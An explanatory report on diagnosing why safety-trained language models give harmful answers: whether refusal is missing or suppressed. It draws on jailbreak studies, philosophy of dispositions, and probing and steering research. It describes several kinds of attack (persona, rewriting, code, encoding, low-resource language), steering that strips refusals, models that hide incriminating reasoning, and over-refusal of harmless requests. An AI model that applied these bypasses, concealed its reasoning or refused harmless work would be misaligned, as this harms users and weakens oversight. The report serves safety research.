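# Missing or Suppressed Alignment: Diagnosing Unsafe Behaviour in Language Models

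## How safety training works and two explanations of its failures

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, like those for help with committing a crime or making a weapon. The training usually works, but when it fails, the model often declines a request in one wording and answers it in another. Researchers have two broad explanations. Either the training never gave the model a tendency to respond safely to that kind of input, or the model has the tendency but something suppresses it. The user gets the harmful answer in both cases, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers build these models and what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

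### From text prediction to refusal

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the network on trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is called a base model. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, stresses that a base model does not follow instructions. It treats a question as text to continue, and it reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including toxic ones.

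Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers repeat the prediction exercise on a much smaller set of examples, each a request paired with a good response. For a harmful request, the good response may be a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare several responses to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one people would prefer. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to train InstructGPT. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which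 had 175 billion weights but had not been trained this way.

Developers have since added to this training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (two configurations of one model) describes post-training towards the values in a written "constitution". Anthropic also employs outside workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its recent models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this helps them follow the company's safety policies.

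The later training stages used far less compute than pretraining, at least in early systems. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second for one day. For the largest InstructGPT models, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2% of the pretraining total. These figures are too old to indicate present proportions, but they show why both explanations of failure are plausible. A short training stage can leave many inputs uncovered, and it can also change which behaviour a network produces without rebuilding the mechanisms underneath.

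Most studies of these failures measure refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that developers have most commonly pursued safety by training models to refuse, and refusals are easy to recognise and count. But refusal is only a proxy for safety. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models for testing, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, and even these occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks, so a refusal does not prove that safety training caused it. A model can also answer safely without refusing, by explaining a dangerous subject in general terms and leaving out the operational detail. OpenAI's main measure on difficult requests is now the rate of "safe completions", which include both these answers and refusals.

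### Activations and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred, to make a prediction. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, the activations depend on the input. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "deposit". A feed-forward network then processes each token by itself. Both add their results to the existing list, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

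A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some differences in meaning correspond to directions in that space. In early word models, as Barolo recounts, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Safety researchers look for directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or refused requests from answered ones.

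Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and that the direction of interest is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To find how far the activation extends along the direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. This sum, called the dot product, is the activation's projection onto the direction. Another activation, (1, −0.5), has a projection of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it has very little of whatever the direction represents.

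If harmful requests mostly score above 1 in this toy model and harmless ones below, the rule "flag anything above 1" is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. Researchers train real probes on many labelled examples. Unlike a probe, steering changes the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Adding three times the direction to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5, and the researcher then checks whether the model refuses more often. In ablation, researchers set a chosen internal component to zero to see what depends on it. Subtracting twice the direction from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is exactly 0. Researchers can also ablate a whole attention head by setting its output to zero.

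Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, so its effects last. It is further training of an existing model on new examples, and anyone with access to the weights can do it. LoRA, a common method that takes relatively little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices alongside them. Fine-tuning can strengthen or remove a model's refusals, depending on the examples.

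### One request in two wordings

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from OpenAI's own models in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, how to set off pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full, with figures and recommended parts, when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

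The model's written reasoning also differed. In the published excerpts, the model treats the engineering version as a technical calculation and goes straight to what the answer should contain. In its reasoning about the suspicious version, it classifies the prompt as a request for instructions for an explosive or incendiary device, cites the policy against these, and concludes that it must refuse.

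On the first explanation, o3's training had taught it to refuse requests whose wording showed signs of bad intent. The neutral version lacked those signs, so nothing in the model favoured refusing it. The safety disposition (a tendency to respond safely across a stated class of inputs) was missing for requests of that kind. On the second explanation, o3 had a safety disposition that covered both versions, but a strong tendency to answer technical questions suppressed it in the neutral one.

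Yuan and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They argue that refusal training centres on the intent a prompt implies, and so becomes brittle where the intent is unclear. The reasoning excerpts fit that account but cannot settle it, because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of the computation that produces its answer. That record may be getting less complete, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The activations inside o3 may have marked the neutral request as hazardous without the written reasoning showing it. One can also dispute whether the neutral version deserved a refusal, since the material is common in fireworks. But o3 was still inconsistent, because it gave out under one wording exactly what it withheld under the other.

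GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to produce safe completions, withheld the details under the neutral wording too. This is encouraging for the training method, but it doesn't help diagnose o3's failure, because the new training could have created a disposition that o3 lacked or strengthened one it already had. The two models also differ in many ways besides their safety training.

Both kinds of failure can occur in principle. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes experiments in which student models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. On the training tasks, the safe teacher was about as easy to copy as the unsafe one. The students' error was 0.1 in both cases on a simulated drone-flying task, and 1.38 against 1.00, with overlapping margins, for language-model agents doing customer-management work. On new tasks, the safe teacher's behaviour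 carried over considerably less well than the unsafe teacher's. A model can therefore behave safely on its training tasks but lack the disposition to do so on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an everyday version of this problem, in which users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in its training data.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives a constructed example of suppression, in which a model contains several policies, each tied to some condition. Training such a model may change which policy it follows without changing the policies themselves. If safety training works this way, a safe policy can remain intact in the network while some feature of the input triggers a different one. The set-ups are deliberately simple and artificial, so they show that this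 mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The best-known attempt to sort these failures by cause is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* studies jailbreaks, which are requests modified to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give, and proposes two causes. "Competing objectives" arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an input can make the first two goals conflict with the third. "Mismatched generalization" arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and act on inputs that its safety training does not extend to.

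They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the most capable models available, on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When asked directly, GPT-4 refused 94% of the requests and Claude refused all of them. But each model answered every one of the 32 requests under at least one of 28 attacks. The researchers also tried the three strongest attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

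The best evidence for competing objectives comes from matched controls. Two families of attack that set instruction-following against refusal got answers from GPT-4 on 22% and 25% of the requests. Similar prompts without the conflict got answers on 6% and 0%, so the unusual form alone did not account for the result. Some of that conflict is built into training. Wei and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning penalised the model for drifting from the base model, so safety had to be traded off against behaviour learned in pretraining. Human preferences are another source of conflict because, as *Suan* (2026) observes, users can prefer responses with harmful content. Some methods therefore add a separate penalty for unsafe answers.

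Part of the evidence for mismatched generalization comes from comparing models. When the researchers disguised requests in a text encoding, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 could read the encoding, which made it vulnerable to the disguised requests, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones.

Competing objectives resemble suppression, and mismatched generalization resembles a missing disposition, but both matches are loose. GPT-4 refused the other 66% of the encoded requests, so its tendency to refuse had at least partly carried over to a kind of text that its safety training probably never contained. It is unclear from the counts whether this tendency was absent for the remaining third or present but too weak. Failures attributed to competing objectives are also ambiguous. An input that sets instructions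 against safety may also be one on which nobody trained the model to refuse, in which case the conflict exposes a gap in training rather than overriding a tendency to refuse. The strongest attacks in the study combined both principles, and *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which still uses the two labels, acknowledges that in practice both mechanisms probably operate at once.

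Wei and colleagues classified causes of failure, while "missing" and "suppressed" describe the state of a model. They could not inspect that state because both companies kept their weights private, and they acknowledged having only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. They left the question of whether the results of safety training are visible inside a network to later work.

Their success rates are now out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessors, including attacks from automated attackers that OpenAI kept out of the training. But a higher refusal rate does not show why the remaining attacks succeed, and developers need to know why to choose the right fix. If a disposition is missing, they need to extend training to the neglected inputs, whereas if it is suppressed, they need to find what overrides it and make it harder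 to override. More examples of refusal may do little in the second case if the conflict remains. Wei and colleagues had already made a similar distinction between competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and they expected neither problem to disappear with larger models. They thought that competing objectives might require developers to build human values into pretraining, and that mismatched generalization required safety training to reach as far as the model's abilities.

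## What "missing", "suppressed" and "erased" mean

All of these diagnoses concern a safety disposition, and the class of inputs it covers is part of the claim. Refusing requests for weapons instructions in English is one disposition, and refusing them in any language is a wider one, which a model may lack even if its English record is perfect. For a given class, an unsafe answer can have three explanations:

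- The disposition is missing if training never produced it for the inputs in question.
- It is suppressed if it exists in the model, but something about the input or a later change stops it from showing.
- It is erased if the model once had it and later training destroyed what it depended on.

"Missing" and "erased" can describe models that are in the same state now but have different histories. If later training destroyed every trace of a disposition, nobody could tell from the weights alone that the model had ever had it. To find out, a researcher would need an earlier copy of the model or a record of its training.

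In a fourth state, the model has learned the disposition for a narrower class of inputs than its developers intended. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) calls an ability from pretraining "strongly relevant" to a new task if fine-tuning can adapt it to give correct outputs across the whole range of inputs that the training examples represent. The ability is "weakly relevant" if it works on the examples but not across that range, perhaps because it detects an incidental feature that accompanies the right answer. A model that refuses whenever a request contains alarming words would fit the second description. Strictly speaking, its disposition is missing for calmly worded harmful requests. But tests that resemble the training examples will not reveal the gap, and the developer may only have to extend an existing mechanism to close it.

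### Packed glasses and live wires

To call a disposition suppressed, we need a definition that lets a model have a disposition without acting on it. The obvious definition, a simple conditional, rules this out. Under that definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model is disposed to refuse if it would refuse when asked. A model that answers a harmful request would therefore have no disposition to refuse it, and so nothing to suppress. Philosophers have worked on alternative definitions since at least the 1990s.

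Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992), describes a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. When a cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup would survive a blow, but it is still fragile. Johnston calls this masking. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, uses the word "antidote" for much the same thing. Someone who has taken the antidote to a poison can swallow the poison and live, although the poison has not changed.

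C. B. Martin's "fink" is an imagined device attached to a live wire, meaning one disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. The device detects the touch and instantly makes the wire dead. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) explains the case through causal bases. The basis of a disposition is a property of the object that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, such as the molecular structure of the glass. On Lewis's account, an object has a disposition if it has a property that would do this if the object kept it long enough. A fink removes the basis, while a mask leaves it in place and blocks the process that leads from it to the response.

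Most jailbreaks look more like masks. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so whatever safety training put into them is still there while the model writes the harmful answer. A conflicting instruction might interrupt the steps that normally lead from a harmful request to a refusal. (This assumes that safety training put something there that covers the request, which is the point in dispute.)

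Finks are harder to find, because the stimulus itself has to trigger the loss. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't fit, because it changes the weights before any harmful request arrives. It is closer to another of Lewis's examples, in which glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Fine-tuning that destroys the basis of refusal is erasure. A better candidate for a fink is a prompt that makes the model take on another character. Suppose that refusal depends on an internal state representing a careful assistant, and the prompt replaces that state. The basis is then gone before the model answers, although the weights haven't changed. Whether to call this a fink or a mask depends on whether the disposition belongs to the weights or to the model as it runs on a particular text. Bird gives a human case that is just as hard to classify. An irascible man who thinks anger is a sin might, when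 provoked, take a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, which would be a fink, or bite his tongue, which is more like an antidote.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because packing lies outside the glass, whereas the habit of following instructions that overrides a refusal lies inside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006, revised 2018) describes an imaginary object that has the structure of a fragile glass but also an internal property, a fink, that would remove that structure if the object were struck. The philosopher Sungho Choi denies that this object is fragile, and Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, holds more generally that dispositions cannot have finks inside the thing that bears them. If that also applies to masks, a model whose own instruction-following always defeats refusal on some class of inputs has no disposition to refuse them.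 On Lewis's account, by contrast, a glass can contain one property that would make it break and another that would remove the first, and so be disposed both ways at once. This disagreement matters little for repair, because an engineer wants to know whether the model contains something that would produce refusals if the competing tendency were weaker, and both sides can accept that as a question of fact.

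Choi and Lars Gundersen raise a more troublesome objection, which is that dispositions are never masked. They say that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Applied to models, this would make every suppressed disposition a narrow one. A model would never have had a tendency to refuse harmful requests in general, only those that come without conflicting instructions, unusual encodings and so on. Bird replies that nobody can complete such a list of exceptions, and that a completed list would explain less. For example, someone who has taken an antidote to arsenic will still die of a cobra bite. A disposition "to kill in the absence of any antidote to any poison" cannot explain that death, because an antidote to one poison was present. The same reasoning suggests a rough test for models. If one small internal change restores refusal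 across many unrelated kinds of attack, a single suppressed disposition is a better explanation than many narrow ones.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction. Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed" has made a performance error, whereas someone who speaks only English and can't understand Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin. Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should draw the same distinction when machines fail.

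The method is to remove the obstacle and test again. Babies may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. Babies who watched puppet shows instead stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect things to fall. The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human families and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and neither eyesight nor the choice of answers could explain why they differed from humans.

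Nearly any language model can write a sentence declining to help, but it may lack the tendency to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Competence is a kind of knowledge, but a model could recognise that a request is harmful without having any tendency to refuse it.

It is also unclear how much a fair test may help the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Firestone discusses networks that classified pictures by texture, so they labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. After training on pictures in which texture was useless, they classified by shape. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along, but their original training had not required it. Under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the ability was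 absent because the networks needed training to acquire it. The two verdicts differ because they assume different limits on what a test may change. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question how to tell whether a model failed because it lacks a capability or because it did not invoke it.

### Why "present" needs a control model

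The underlying difficulty can be set out in four steps:

1. To show that a model has a disposition that does not appear in its behaviour, researchers have to change something, in the input or in the model, and see whether the behaviour appears.
2. A strong enough change will make any language model refuse. A prompt can dictate the refusal, steering can push the activations far enough, and retraining can teach refusal from nothing.
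3. If "present" means that some change brings refusal out, then every model has the disposition, including models without any safety training, and "missing" describes nothing.
4. If "present" means that refusal appears without any change, then "suppressed" describes nothing.

A useful claim therefore has to name the intervention, its budget and a control model. The budget might be the size of the change to the activations, or the number of examples and training steps. The control model is one that never had the disposition and goes through the same test. Ideally, it comes from the same base model and was trained to follow instructions without any safety examples.

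Two examples from philosophy show how a test without a control can mislead. Johnston imagines a gold chalice that is not fragile, and an angel who will shatter it if anyone drops it. He calls this mimicking, because the angel causes the breaking. Steering that would force any model to refuse is a similar case, because the steering produces the refusal. Lewis describes a glass that is not fragile but would become fragile if struck, and so break. In a safety test, retraining can likewise create the disposition that the researcher hopes to find.

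Suppose a safety-trained model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English but only 30% in another language. A researcher develops an intervention using only English requests, applies it to the other language, and sees refusals rise to 95%. Whether this shows that the disposition to refuse was there all along depends on the result for the control model.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Share of the remaining gap closed |
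|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model | 30% | 95% | 65 of 70 points, or 93% |
| Control, first possible result | 5% | 20% | 15 of 95 points, or 16% |
| Control, second possible result | 5% | 90% | 85 of 95 points, or 89% |

If the control rises only to 20%, the intervention does little by itself. Most of the effect must then depend on something that the safety-trained model has and the control lacks, which supports suppression. If the control rises to 90%, the intervention can produce refusals without safety training, so the 95% is not evidence that the disposition is suppressed or that it is missing. Both kinds of model would pass this test, so the researcher needs a weaker intervention. A result in between, say 50%, would be weak evidence for suppression.

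Even with a favourable result, the researcher has to count refusals of harmless requests, because the intervention might make the safety-trained model refuse everything in the other language. If these refusals rise from 2% to 4%, the model itself is still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but if they rise to 90%, the intervention is making it refuse most requests whether or not they are harmful.

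"The same test" can also mean either applying the safety-trained model's steering direction to the control or repeating the whole procedure on the control. The first may have no effect merely because the two networks arrange their activations differently, in which case a rise to only 20% would mean very little. The second avoids this problem, but the control may refuse too rarely in English to provide enough examples, so it is safer to report both results.

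A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If the intervention had moved the safety-trained model only from 30% to 35%, the disposition might be missing, or the researcher might have tried the wrong intervention. As with Nim, the evidence that something is missing gets stronger as different fair tests keep failing.

### Hard cases

A base model has had no safety training, but it may refuse a harmful request if the prompt asks it to continue a conversation with a careful assistant, because its pretraining text contains many examples of people declining to do things. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also requires a latent capability to survive small changes of wording, so by its definition this refusal is latent if it appears under many similar prompts. But a general disposition to refuse harmful requests is still missing, because the model tends to refuse only when the text describes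 someone who would, and not when it is given the bare request. If such a prompt produces refusal in a base model, then using it to restore refusal in a safety-trained model doesn't show what safety training left behind.

Does a model have the disposition if it refuses for the wrong reason, such as the alarming words in a request? Some dispositional words require a particular process and others only an outcome, as two of Lewis's examples show. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. Calling the dish fragile would be misleading at best, because fragile things break by a more direct process. HIV kills through other infections, but people still call it a lethal virus. The outcome is enough for counting harmful answers on a fixed set of requests, but predicting what the model will do with new requests requires knowing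 the process. A model that responds to alarming words has the disposition only for requests that contain them.

Conversely, safety training can hide an unsafe tendency. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) built 4,800 questions that ask a model which of ten social groups best fits a description, such as a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer. Models often refuse to answer such questions, and many fairness tests count a refusal as a good result. The researchers used steering to reduce refusal in ten models. Qwen-14B gave a valid answer to 12.85% of the questions without steering and 94.33% with it, while Llama-2-7B went from 19.63% to 100%. A question counted as answered with steering if any of 20 attempts succeeded, which is a fairly lenient standard. The answers were far from evenly spread across the groups. For example, Qwen-14B disproportionately chose Muslims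 when asked about terrorism.

Here, as with restored refusal, steering could have created the bias. Himelstein and colleagues checked that the prompts behind their steering directions contained nothing about social identity, and found that different directions led to similar answers. Two runs of an automated jailbreak, by contrast, produced clearly different patterns of bias, and the researchers concluded that the jailbreak had introduced bias of its own. They then ran an established bias test with and without steering, and the scores barely changed. The score for appearance, for instance, went from 15.51 to 15.13. This was a weak check, because steering lowered refusals on the test's ambiguous questions only from 73% to 69%, leaving most of the behaviour unchanged. The researchers also had no control model known to lack the biases. The agreement between directions is the best evidence that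 the biases were already there, although a forced choice among ten groups will make almost any model look partial to some of them.

If Himelstein and colleagues are right, refusal keeps the model's bias from showing but doesn't remove it. The same model is disposed to refuse these questions but not to treat the groups equally, so whether it counts as safe depends on which response the researcher chose as the safe one.

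### Is the difference one of degree?

Some philosophers would doubt that these states have sharp boundaries. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a simple conditional can't express differences of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond in some way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Vetter suggests that a thing is fragile if it could break easily. On this view, the model in the worked example is more disposed to refuse in English than in the other language, and "missing" refers to the low end of the scale. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) is among the attempts to measure the difference between surfacing an old capability and teaching a new one.

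Refusal and the effort needed to restore it both come in degrees, but on different scales. Two models can both refuse 30% of requests in some language and still need different repairs, because a small intervention may bring one of them to 95% and leave the other where it was. A defender of the degree view could include slightly altered versions of each model among the relevant cases, and the two models would then differ in degree. That seems fair, but it reintroduces the intervention and its budget. It also requires deciding which cases to count and how to weight them, which is extremely difficult according to the encyclopedia. This is a practical problem for language models, because a model that refuses 30% of one set of requests may refuse 60% of another.

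### The argument from jailbreaks

One common argument holds that jailbreaks already show alignment is missing rather than suppressed. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on an online forum, considers only plainly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. It argues that a model that has read the internet can tell such requests are bad, and apparently does so even while jailbroken. The essay also argues that the training was clear, since no human rater would have marked the recipe as a good response. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, yet each time they block one kind of attack, others appear. The essay concludes that instead of the rule against helping people do serious harm, safety training taught models narrow proxies that produce refusals on familiar inputs. This is goal misgeneralization,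 in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

In this report's terms, the essay diagnoses a disposition narrower than its developers intended. Its evidence fits suppression about as well, because a model that had learned the full rule would also recognise the request as harmful and answer it if some other tendency overrode the rule. The endless supply of new attacks also fits both diagnoses. Each repair might cover only one more set of inputs, or a single disposition might have as many antidotes as Bird thinks poisons have.

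A commenter on the essay also objected that alignment belongs to the characters a model can play, not to the model itself. On this view, a role-play attack leaves the careful assistant as well-behaved as before but makes the model play a different character. The essay's author accepted much of this but replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. That is true for anyone deciding whether to release a model. For diagnosis, though, the commenter is describing suppression, which would call for a different repair, making the careful assistant harder to displace.

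The same commenter pointed out that some attacks tell the model a false story in which answering would be right. A model that answers for this reason has been deceived, and the trick would hardly work on a model that gave no weight to moral reasons. Another participant objected that many attacks are strings of apparent gibberish, which cannot work by making the model believe something false. Both kinds of attack exist, so jailbreaks probably do not all have the same diagnosis. The essay's claim that a jailbroken model still recognises the harm is also about the model's internal state, and the essay offers little evidence for it beyond what such a model must have read.

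## Recognising harm without refusing: what probes can show

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether it still recognises harm when a jailbreak succeeds. This helps with diagnosis because a refusal takes three steps. The model has to represent the request as harmful (harm recognition), that representation has to push it towards refusing, and it then has to write the refusal. An attack can interfere with any of these steps, and some reasoning models seem to move towards refusing as they reason, then lose that tendency just before they answer. A refusal rate doesn't show which step failed, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a broken link between recognition and refusal needs the opposite repair from a degraded representation of harm.

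Behavioural tests alone show that a model can recognise harm when asked about it separately and fail to recognise it when acting. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests of agents that operate a computer by reading screens and acting on them. When the same models were separately asked to judge the pages, those with reasoning switched on said to stop on 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of matched harmless ones. As agents, they still confirmed harmful actions, and asking them at the moment of confirmation reduced this by only 11.5 percentage points. Part of the problem was that the relevant fact was often several screens back. In those cases, agents said to stop in only 2–14% of harmful tasks, compared with 29–45% when the fact was on the current screen.

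*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that process both images and text, sorts responses by recognition and refusal:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response shows recognition of harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Response shows no recognition of harm | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Blind refusals can make a model with degraded understanding look safe. Informed compliance is the outcome that suggests suppression, but the audit relies on an AI judge that is given only the written response.

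### How a probe is trained

To train a probe for harm, researchers label a set of requests as harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. The model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then fit one probe weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset. In logistic regression, a common choice, the probe's estimate of the probability that a request is harmful is

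p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the activation, w is the list of probe weights, b is the offset and w · h is the dot product. Training looks for values of w and b that make p high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. It does this by minimising −log p for the harmful requests and −log(1 − p) for the harmless ones, usually with a penalty on large weights.

In the earlier two-number example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold of 1 correspond to w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The activation (2, 1) gives w · h + b = 1 and p ≈ 0.73, and (1, −0.5) gives −0.8 and p ≈ 0.31.

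A simpler method subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction that researchers can use to classify requests or steer the model. Whichever method they use, they need to test it on requests outside the training set. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

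### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request. They used requests without jailbreaks, including harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

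At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer tended to lie closer to the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by behaviour, so those same requests tended to lie closer to the harmless ones that the model answered. The model had processed the full request by both points, so the difference can't be due to the model having seen more of the request at one than at the other.

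Zhao and colleagues then used steering to test whether the two directions had different effects. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the directions could not be told apart by refusals alone. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals.

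The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. The steering result has also replicated only in part. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that a harm direction reversed 33% of one Qwen model's judgements. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was initially 23%, but it fell to zero in a stricter test that included random directions of matched size.

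Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreaks, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. A detector they built from the harm signal was 75% accurate on persuasion attacks that had worked against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also largely remained after fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests.

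### Three kinds of jailbreak

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three kinds of attack. Persona attacks ask the model to play a character, rewriting attacks rephrase the request so that it seems innocent, and code attacks hide it in a programming task. The researchers computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, then measured successful jailbreaks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, were as follows:

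| Input | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona attack | High | Low |
| Rewriting attack | Below that of harmless requests | High |
| Code attack | Low | Low |

The persona attack is the only clear case of suppression. A plain harmful request raises both the harm signal and the refusal signal. Adding a persona lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal high. The model still recognises the harm, as it normally does before refusing, but something in the prompt seems to stop it from refusing.

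Under the rewriting attack, the model shows no sign of recognising harm, so there is no evidence that the attack overrides such recognition. The model may lack a disposition to refuse requests phrased this way, or the phrasing may hide harm that it would otherwise detect. The high refusal signal is puzzling because the model answered anyway. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal, or a direction computed from plain requests may track something else in rewritten ones, such as a sensitive subject.

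The code attack looks harmless on both measures. This would happen if training had never taught the model to recognise harm in code, or if the model had learned to recognise it but the code format disrupted that recognition. Chua and colleagues describe low signals as "suppressed", but the measurements show only that the signals are lower than for plain harmful requests, which would also be the case if they had never arisen.

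The researchers also computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, both signals returned strongly under persona and rewriting attacks and moderately under code attacks. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is producing, but too late to change course. By then, however, the model's input includes the harmful text it has written, which is explicit and so probably easier to recognise than a disguised request. The result therefore shows that the model can recognise harmful content, but not that it recognised the request as harmful.

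The pattern was less clear-cut on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Persona and rewriting attacks both had moderate to high scores on both signals, while the code attack again resembled a harmless request. Assigning one diagnosis to each kind of attack would therefore be risky. Even models with the same training recipe can have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with the same pretraining data and safety training. When only the random seed of pretraining differed, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in just 27% of pairs.

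### Tying recognition to refusal

If a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, an obvious repair is to train the two signals to rise together. Chua and colleagues did this with LoRA and called the method HARC, for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For each harmful request, the training tries to reduce this penalty:

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with the two directions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and m is a target. If m were 0.5, a request with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty grows when either signal is positive. The method applies similar penalties to the opening of the model's answer, adds ordinary refusal examples, and keeps responses to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

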